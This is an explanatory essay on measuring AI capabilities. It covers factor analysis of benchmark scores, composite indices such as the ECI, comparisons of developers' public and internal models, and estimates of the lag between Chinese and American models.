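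This gain doesn't show that economic work is a separate ability. The other three economic benchmarks were always among the eleven used for prediction, and Zhu didn't test hiding all four at once. Three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. The scores seem to contain useful information beyond one average, but that information isn't specific to economic work.

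The gain from using three factors instead of the average also depends on the prediction method. Both linear methods predicted all four economic benchmarks more accurately with three factors. Two tree-based methods, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data at thresholds, did better with the average on all four, and using three factors raised their squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear results deserve more weight because the tree-based methods were less accurate even with the average, and 96 examples are few for training them.

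The structural and predictive tests can give different results because the structural test requires a stronger second dimension. That dimension had to account for more variance than one and a half benchmarks, but a much weaker one can still reduce prediction errors by a few hundredths.

### How pooling old and new models inflates agreement

In this invented example, four models come out each spring, and each has a coding score and a vision score.

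| Season | Coding and vision scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | (25, 25), (25, 35), (35, 25), (35, 35) | 0 |
| Spring 2025 | (45, 45), (45, 55), (55, 45), (55, 55) | 0 |
| Spring 2026 | (65, 65), (65, 75), (75, 65), (75, 75) | 0 |
| All twelve models | | 0.91 |

Within any season, models' coding and vision scores are uncorrelated. Across all twelve models the correlation is 0.91, because every model from a later season beats every model from an earlier one at both. The variance between seasons is about 267 and the variance within them is 25, which gives a correlation of 267/(267 + 25), or 0.91. With only the first two seasons, the correlation would be 0.80. Subtracting each season's average from its scores brings the correlation back to 0.

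The average of the two scores would track progress from year to year very well. But it would be 70 for both the 2026 model that is better at coding and the one that is better at vision, so a buyer who needs one of those skills couldn't use it to choose between the models.

Real correlations are also high. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover models with a wide range of release dates. METR's time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common. Similarly, when the essay *a fast and loose clustering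 of llm benchmarks* tried to group tests by content, its first method grouped them by when they came out, and therefore by which models had taken them.

Release dates explain only part of the agreement between benchmarks. In Krakauer's data, which cover 19 models on five benchmarks, removing the time trend cut the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) adjusted for model size instead, using 4,395 models and 19 reasoning and language tasks, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So models released around the same time probably share a general factor, though a weaker one than the pooled data suggest.

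It is harder to say whether the first component is getting weaker. Krakauer divided models into periods and found that the component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 80% and then to 64%, which could mean that models are specializing. But those figures come from only eight, seven and four models. Four models can produce at most three components, so even random scores would give the first one at least a third of the variance. Krakauer also sees hidden specialization in the correlations that remain after removing the first component, which average −0.24. Much of that negative average comes from the method itself. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in a component, removing it leaves five remainders that sum to about zero for each model, and that alone produces an average correlation near −0.25. The pairs that stay positively correlated, competition mathematics with graduate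 science and simple arithmetic problems with short coding tasks, are more informative.

Adjusting for date also removes real progress, since newer models have better data and training methods. Someone measuring the pace of AI progress wants to keep the rise that all the benchmarks share, though that rise doesn't help in choosing between two models from the same month.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

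In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon and colleagues (2025) found eight. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one, which explained 75% of the total variance. The studies differ in their models, tests and rules for counting factors.

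| Study | Data | Rule | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | The same | Bayesian information criterion | 4 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Parallel analysis | 5 |
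| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 benchmarks | Eigenvalue above 1, and a threshold for total variance explained | 8 |

Zhu's data show how the rule alone affects the number of factors. The Bayesian information criterion rewards a better fit and penalizes extra parameters, so it can keep a factor that explains little variance if that factor improves the fit to the correlations. Other researchers use different standards. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with one to twelve dimensions and chose four, while *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) chose three because the pattern stayed stable when the data were split at random.

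Keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1 is lenient when there are many benchmarks and few models, because random scores alone would put many components above 1. Parallel analysis corrects for this, but it becomes more sensitive as the number of models grows, which may be one reason Kearns found five factors. The choice of tests also matters, since adding four vision tests to a set that has one can create a vision factor even if the models don't change.

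The scale used to express scores can change how much of the variance the first factor explains. With raw scores, Kearns found that the first factor explained 72% of the common variance. When the analysis put scores on an S-curve scale and included model size, that share fell to 41%, and a second factor explained 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. However, the S-curve scale gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, without size, so the change of scale seems to explain the drop better. In Zhu's study, which calculated the share differently, a similar change of scale raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

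### General ability plus something else

One and many aren't the only options. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six structures using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. They preferred one with a general factor and an extra factor for each benchmark:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a_j g_m + c_j s_mk − d_j)

In this equation, g_m is the model's general ability, s_mk is its additional strength or weakness on benchmark k, and d_j reflects how hard question j is. The slopes a_j and c_j set how much the general and benchmark-specific abilities count for that question. On withheld data, the equation separated correct from incorrect answers better than general ability alone, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

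Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by an estimate of general ability that also accounted for model size, tuning and who had submitted the model. The new order was similar to the leaderboard's, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in that group. A total score may therefore be a poor way to pick the best models, even if it is good enough for finding strong ones.

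The case for several scales is clearer in the version of the ECI that includes people. Most people beat many models on puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score near chance on graduate-level science questions, so no single ranking fits both kinds of test. Giving each test-taker four abilities (abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests) predicted left-out scores much better than giving each one ability. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits found different axes until the modellers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The evidence for more than one scale is therefore stronger than the evidence for any test-taker's exact position on the four.

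Benchmark names are a poor guide to which scales to use. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with each other. The scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or grading by another model) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as the concept the tests were meant to measure. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. These patterns held separately for models released before and after October 2024. An apparent "coding factor" could therefore partly reflect how coding tests are graded.

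A single scale fits safety tests less well than capability tests. Desai and colleagues found that models which score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on accepting harmless ones, so an average of the two could stay flat while a model becomes far more cautious. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared one to four dimensions using 134 models and 5,055 questions, and clearly rejected a single dimension on both of its criteria. Parallel analysis supported up to 22 dimensions, but that method overcounts when questions far outnumber models, and only two or three components stood out.

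### What a general factor could mean

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second component was borderline by parallel analysis. It contrasted agentic tasks with vision and advanced mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it.

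Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers raise them all at once because customers want them all. Past benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the forecasts differ. In a contingent world, each skill improves only while someone pays for it, so a skill that nobody trains or tests may not improve. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent view. An unusual benchmark that developers hadn't trained for would be a better test, but outsiders can't confirm that a benchmark qualifies because they don't know what was in the training data.

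One index is a reasonable summary of broad progress under either explanation. Zhu's simple average explained most of the variation in benchmarks it did not include. The ECI's rank correlations with its own benchmarks have a median of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.46. Epoch AI notes that the median is high partly because those benchmarks are inputs to the index.

An index is much less useful for comparing models released at about the same time. Zhu's average was off by about half a standard deviation when predicting a hidden benchmark score. That is accurate enough to separate models from different generations, but two current models may differ by less than this error. An index is also weak evidence about work unlike the tasks in its benchmarks. Zhu's tests used only leaderboard scores, so they can't show whether any of these numbers predicts performance in a real job.

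### A checklist for a published index

1. **Which skills does it cover, and with how many tests each?** A skill with only one test can't show up as a separate factor. Scoring rules can also exclude tests. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style ratings out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.
2. **Which models and dates lie behind the claimed agreement?** Look for correlations among models released within a few months of each other, or for results adjusted for release date. A high correlation across six years says little about this season's models.
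3. **How did the publisher decide that one dimension was enough?** Ask which rule it used, whether it chose the rule before seeing the results, and whether another rule gives a different count.
4. **Can the index predict a test that it doesn't include?** The publisher should compare its error with that of several scores per model, and name the prediction method. It is a stricter check to hide a whole group of similar tests.
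5. **Does a new benchmark add anything?** Zhu suggests running both tests. A benchmark that forms its own factor after date adjustment, and that several factors predict better than one average, adds a distinct ability. One that passes only the predictive test shares finer structure with the other benchmarks, and one that passes neither mostly measures general progress again.
6. **Do the tests share a format or a grader?** If all the coding tests use one kind of grader and all the science tests use another, the difference between the two groups may have little to do with coding or science.
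7. **Does each score describe a system that someone can actually use?** Because Epoch AI keeps a model's best result on each benchmark, one ECI score can combine reasoning settings and providers that no user would run together.
8. **What happens when a benchmark turns out to be faulty?** The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers, and Epoch AI rescaled the scores to allow for them. A publisher should say which results it has corrected and how.
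9. **Can readers see the separate scores?** Because an index can undersell specialized models, someone who needs one field should look at the scores for it before the index.

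## Comparing developers

The ECI and similar indices score models, but people often want to know which company is ahead. Each company offers many models with several settings each, so an evaluator has to pick one to represent the company. The evaluator then has to run the chosen models under equal conditions and place them on a common scale, and can then check where each model does better or worse than its overall level predicts.

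### Choosing a model for each company

A common way to compare developers is to take each company's highest-scoring public model on a given date. Other rules, such as taking the newest model, can change the order. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts their capabilities at 2.09 and 2.22, so Anthropic is ahead on newest models. But GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and OpenAI's o3-mini, at 2.29, was already public, so OpenAI is slightly ahead on best models in the same month.

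Release dates also affect the comparison. GPT-5 scores 2.65 in the same list and Claude Opus 4 scores 2.26, a gap equal to about eight and a half months of progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year. But GPT-5 is the newer model, and OpenAI had reached Opus 4's level with o1, which scores 2.28, only about five months before Anthropic did.

Differences between leading companies are often no larger than the effect of such choices. The ten best models in the paper, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another, equivalent to four to five months of progress.

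### Equal conditions, and a ranking that reversed

Developers' own comparisons rarely test models under the same conditions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it reported that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the comparison used Astra's "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable's maximum setting, which don't correspond to a common number of tokens. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

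The nine tasks missing from Fable's average could change the size of Astra's lead. If Fable had averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, full marks on the other nine would raise its average to 53.7%, and zero on all of them would lower it to 46.3%. Astra's lead could therefore be anything from 1.8 to 9.2 points. Scoring both models on only the 113 shared tasks would remove this uncertainty.

Which company leads on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, depends on the setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, but only with an adapter for its provider's models (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in the standard setup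 as 79%. Comparing the best published scores would put OpenAI 21 points ahead, but Anthropic leads by almost nine points in the setup that both models used.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for its adapter. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it selects, but OpenAI's models work better when they can also keep their earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining that reasoning and compressing long histories tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With both settings on, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup.

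The adapted score still doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic. That comparison would require Anthropic to have the same chance to build an adapter for Fable, under the same limit on tokens or cost. The standard result is also narrow, because it shows only which model performs better with one particular way of keeping notes.

### Reading the residuals

Once models are on a common scale, an evaluator can look for specialization in the residuals. A residual is a model's actual score on a benchmark minus the score predicted from its overall capability. Suppose a model has a capability of 2.0, and a coding test has a difficulty of 1.6 and a slope of 1. The predicted score is σ(0.4), or about 60%. If the model scores 70%, its residual is about +10 points.

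A positive residual means that a model did better on a test than its general capability predicts, but a rival with a negative residual may still score higher. If the first model scores 70% and a rival with a capability of 3.0 scores 78% against a predicted 80%, the rival's residual is −2, yet it leads by eight points. Each model's residuals also tend to balance out, because the fit sets its capability between its better and worse results. An index with many coding tests will raise a coding specialist's capability estimate and so make the model look weaker at everything else.

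In 2025, Ho and colleagues compared models' benchmark scores with predicted scores. On the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimized more for code and less for multimodal tasks, and that Google DeepMind did the reverse.

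The word "weak" is fair because many of the scores came from outside sources with varying setups, and a change of setup alone can create or hide a residual. The equation also fits some benchmarks better than others, explaining on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results and 71% on those with more than 25. Better evidence would come from testing several models per company in the same setup and predicting their scores from a fit that left out the benchmark in question.

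These residuals describe models that have since been replaced, and the newer evidence is less direct. OpenAI's November 2026 results give GPT-6.2 Astra more than twice Fable 5.2's pass rate on the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, while Fable leads on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup. If a single scale captured the models' abilities, the same model would be expected to lead on both tests, so the reversal could reflect specialization. It could also come from differences in how the tests were run, since OpenAI supplied the legal figures. The legal pass rate also magnifies small differences, because one material factual error reduces a submission's score to zero.

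### Public models and internal ones

A company's public frontier is the best performance among the models it has released. Its internal frontier also counts models that only its staff can use, so it is never lower and usually rises first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites an October 2026 post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Dating Anthropic's progress by release would place the advance from Mythos four months late.

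A constant delay between training and release shifts a developer's trend line without changing its slope, but a variable delay changes the slope too. Suppose a developer finishes training a model every six months, each scoring 10 points higher than the last, so that it improves by 20 points a year. It releases the first model one month after training, the second after four months and the third after one month. The releases are then nine months and three months apart. Outsiders using release dates would measure a rate of about 13 points a year and then 40, although the developer was improving at 20 points a year throughout.

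In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, which had come out only that month. Outsiders can't reliably estimate how capable unreleased models are by guessing from computing power, either. 机器之心 also reports a statement by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that people tend to overestimate how much computing power the company's models need, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train.

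A developer's internal data can include the same model more than once. In a chart of Anthropic's models, two unreleased entries share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) interprets each pair as the same underlying model at different stages of training. If so, each pair adds less evidence about the trend than two separate models would.

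### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That chart comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside look so far at one company's most advanced internal models. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

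The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to scores over time and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. METR estimated this ratio at 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that were not yet public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these newer models finished training between July and October 2026.

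In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the internal models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Public models alone would leave that possibility open. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If dprkay is right, the lasting change in pace is smaller than METR's ratio suggests.

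The estimate depends on METR's choices too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR adds that the index may overstate general improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

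METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gives little weight to polls in which staff reported being up to 12 times as productive, partly because individual productivity doesn't measure how fast the whole company is progressing.

Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Outsiders can criticise the published slope ratio, but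 they have to trust METR for much of the case behind its overall judgement. METR also writes that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

OpenAI has published a different kind of internal record. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

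loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct token)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports losses on text from the company's codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses are equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

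Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed this record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is so large partly because the earlier slope was close to zero. If the true earlier rate had been 0.03 a year, the ratio would be 5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, mostly through later stages of training. thezvi also raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. That could have hidden some earlier progress, but the change happened in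 2024, so it can't by itself explain a break in 2026.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a similar explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model codenamed Spud, around March 2026. Such a backlog would make loss fall steeply, but the fall would slow once the backlog ran out. AI-driven research could sustain the fall for longer. A few months of data aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

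### Why these ratios can't rank the companies

It would be tempting to set OpenAI's sevenfold speed-up beside Anthropic's twofold one and conclude that OpenAI is accelerating more. But the AECI measures finished models, while loss measures only the result of pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Figures from Kaplan's article, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports them, show how far the two measures can diverge:

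| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 AECI points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four models but only the third-best AECI. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

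The baselines differ as well. METR compared Anthropic with its own pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and OpenAI with its own pace from 2022 onwards. Even in the same units, ratios to a company's own past pace wouldn't show which company is faster. A company that goes from 5 to 15 points a year has tripled its pace but is still slower than one that goes from 15 to 20.

Anthropic has also published its loss curve, but each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, readers can compare the curves' shapes but not their heights. To compare heights, both companies would have to test their models on the same unseen text and divide the total loss by the text's length in bytes, since their models split text into different tokens. Even then, a company that trained on more text of that type would have an advantage.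 OpenAI also tracks how often its agents succeed at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, that rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, but it can't be converted into the other measures.

The public ECI does allow a comparison of speeds, but only for released models. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist split the index by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic's earlier rate had been slightly higher than OpenAI's, so it is now improving faster, and it has caught up.

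On this account, each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole did not double its speed twice. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's change came from the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made earlier, rather than mainly from the work of AI research assistants. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. nostalgebraist's account may also help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer, since the combined baseline would already contain OpenAI's speed-up. But the data for each company are sparse and noisy, and a few strong or weak releases could move the break in either company's trend.

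### Academic tests of older models

Much of the published evidence about what these companies' models can do comes from models that were already out of date when tested. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. For the 12,668 papers in its main comparison, the median gap between the tested models and the best public model at the time of testing was 10.45 ECI points. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, that is around nine months of progress. The gap was widening by about 4 points a year.

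The gap widened partly because the frontier began to advance faster. If researchers had always tested models that were nine months old, the gap would have grown from about 6 points when the frontier was rising by 8 points a year to about 11 when it was rising by 15. That increase of about 5 points is less than the measured gap grew in a year and a half, so researchers must also have tested older models or relied more on weaker ones.

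The size of the gap is less certain than the number of papers suggests. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated when testing took place, so the audit estimated most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. The estimated dates may exaggerate the typical gap, or researchers who report their test dates may also choose newer models.

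The audit separates two reasons a tested model can fall short of the frontier. Temporal lag means newer models have come out. Tier lag means the researchers tested a weaker model, such as GPT-4o mini, when a stronger one from the same family, such as GPT-4o, was available and had been released within 90 days of it. Tier lag is especially misleading in comparisons of companies. If researchers test one company's small model against another's flagship, they may report a large difference that mostly reflects their choice of models.

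Papers often omit the settings that would help readers correct for this. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Yet the audit estimates that about half of the abstracts it examined drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. The audit did not rerun any experiments with newer models, so it does not prove the results wrong. A finding that GPT-4o mini failed at a diagnosis task may be accurate, but it is poor evidence about OpenAI's best model and even weaker evidence about other developers' best models.

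## Turning a gap between countries into months

Estimates published in 2026 put China's best AI models 2.7%, 6%, seven months or eight months behind America's. The 2.7% comes from Stanford's AI Index, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The 6% is Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June, summarized in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, and in April CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) compared the two countries' best scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and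 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 47.

All of these figures can be right, because they measure different things and come from different tests and dates. The percentages compare two scores, 65 against 47 is a difference in level, and the months measure how long ago American models were as capable as Chinese ones are now. Epoch AI's seven months is an average of lags that ranged from four months to 14, so a lag of eight months in one April doesn't contradict it.

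### What a percentage gap means

The AI Index's 2.7% comes from Arena's ratings, which are based on visitors' votes. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rating, 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464. Arena's formula converts the difference of 39 points into the American model's chance of winning a vote:

1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.556

Leaving ties aside, voters should therefore prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

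The 2.7% is the 39-point gap divided by a rating of 1,464. This percentage is meaningless because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the gap would be 8.4%, but voters would still prefer the American model 56% of the time.

Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes the AI Index's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed". A 56% win rate supports that for the kinds of answers Arena's visitors ask for and can judge. It is much weaker evidence about long technical tasks, where a voter may not notice that one answer is wrong. The Next Web reports that the gap fell from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7%, but this trend is doubtful because the 2023 figures are differences in benchmark scores, not Arena ratings.

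A percentage gap makes more sense if zero on the scale means a model got nothing right. Coverage of Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate refers to LiveBench, a set of tests with objectively checkable answers. If the best American model scores 80% on such a test, a 6% gap puts the best Chinese model at about 75%. But the gap will shrink as both models approach the maximum score, whatever happens to the lag in months. The gap can also change quickly. According to ChinaTechNews.com, it averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, when the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model.

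### Three ways to compute a lag

A lag in months doesn't depend on where a scale puts its zero. But two models rarely have exactly the same score, so the analyst has to choose which American model to match with a Chinese one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes three ways to choose and applies them to Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. K3's preliminary ECI score was 155.5, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and below GPT-5.4 Pro.

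One method matches K3 to the American model with the next higher score, GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 4.4 months earlier. Another matches it to the model with the next lower score, GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out 5.3 months earlier. The American frontier passed K3's score at some point between those two releases, so the gap is between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

The third method fits a line to each country's record-setting models and measures the horizontal distance between the lines. If the American line is U(t) = u₀ + u₁t and the Chinese line is C(t) = c₀ + c₁t, the lag at date t is:

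lag(t) = t − (C(t) − u₀)/u₁

The fraction is the date when the American line reached the Chinese line's current height. The lag changes by 1 − c₁/u₁ months each month, so it stays constant if both lines rise equally fast. If American models gained 14 points a year and Chinese models 12, the lag would grow by one month every seven months.

| Method | K3's lag on the ECI | K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index |
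|---|---|---|
| Next American model above | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |
| Next American model below | 5.3 months | 1.6 months |
| Distance between trend lines | 6.1 months | 2.9 months |

The right match for K3 is the first American model to reach its level, even if a later one has a closer score. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5 scored higher than K3 and came out 37 days earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher, but it came out only seven days before K3. Using it would understate the lag, because an American model had passed that level at least a month before K3 came out.

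scaling01 prefers trend lines because they neither systematically overstate nor understate the lag and also show whether it is growing. Their weakness is that they hide a recent change of pace. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 did much better than the Chinese trend would suggest, and one release can't show whether that was a lucky result or a lasting change. On the ECI there was less to explain. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, points out that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line.

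K3's lag depended more on the choice of index than on the choice of method. scaling01 trusts the ECI more as a measure of general capability, partly because agentic work and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. Moonshot AI's own selection of 35 benchmarks was even more favorable to K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity.

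K3's ECI score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. At the recent frontier rate of 14 points a year, that range equals almost four months of progress, more than the difference between the three methods' estimates.

The date assigned to the American model can have a similar effect. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, dated 25 July 2025, scores 145.3. OpenAI's o3 scores 146.8 and has two dates, its announcement on 20 December 2024 and its release on 16 April 2025. The Chinese model was 3.3 months behind o3 measured from o3's release and 7.1 months behind measured from its announcement.

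The lag also depends on whether it is measured at the Chinese model's release or today. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the day Moonshot AI announced it. If no better Chinese model had appeared by mid-October, China's lag would have grown to 7.4 to 8.3 months, even though no score had changed. A country's current lag grows by one day every day until it releases a better model, then drops.

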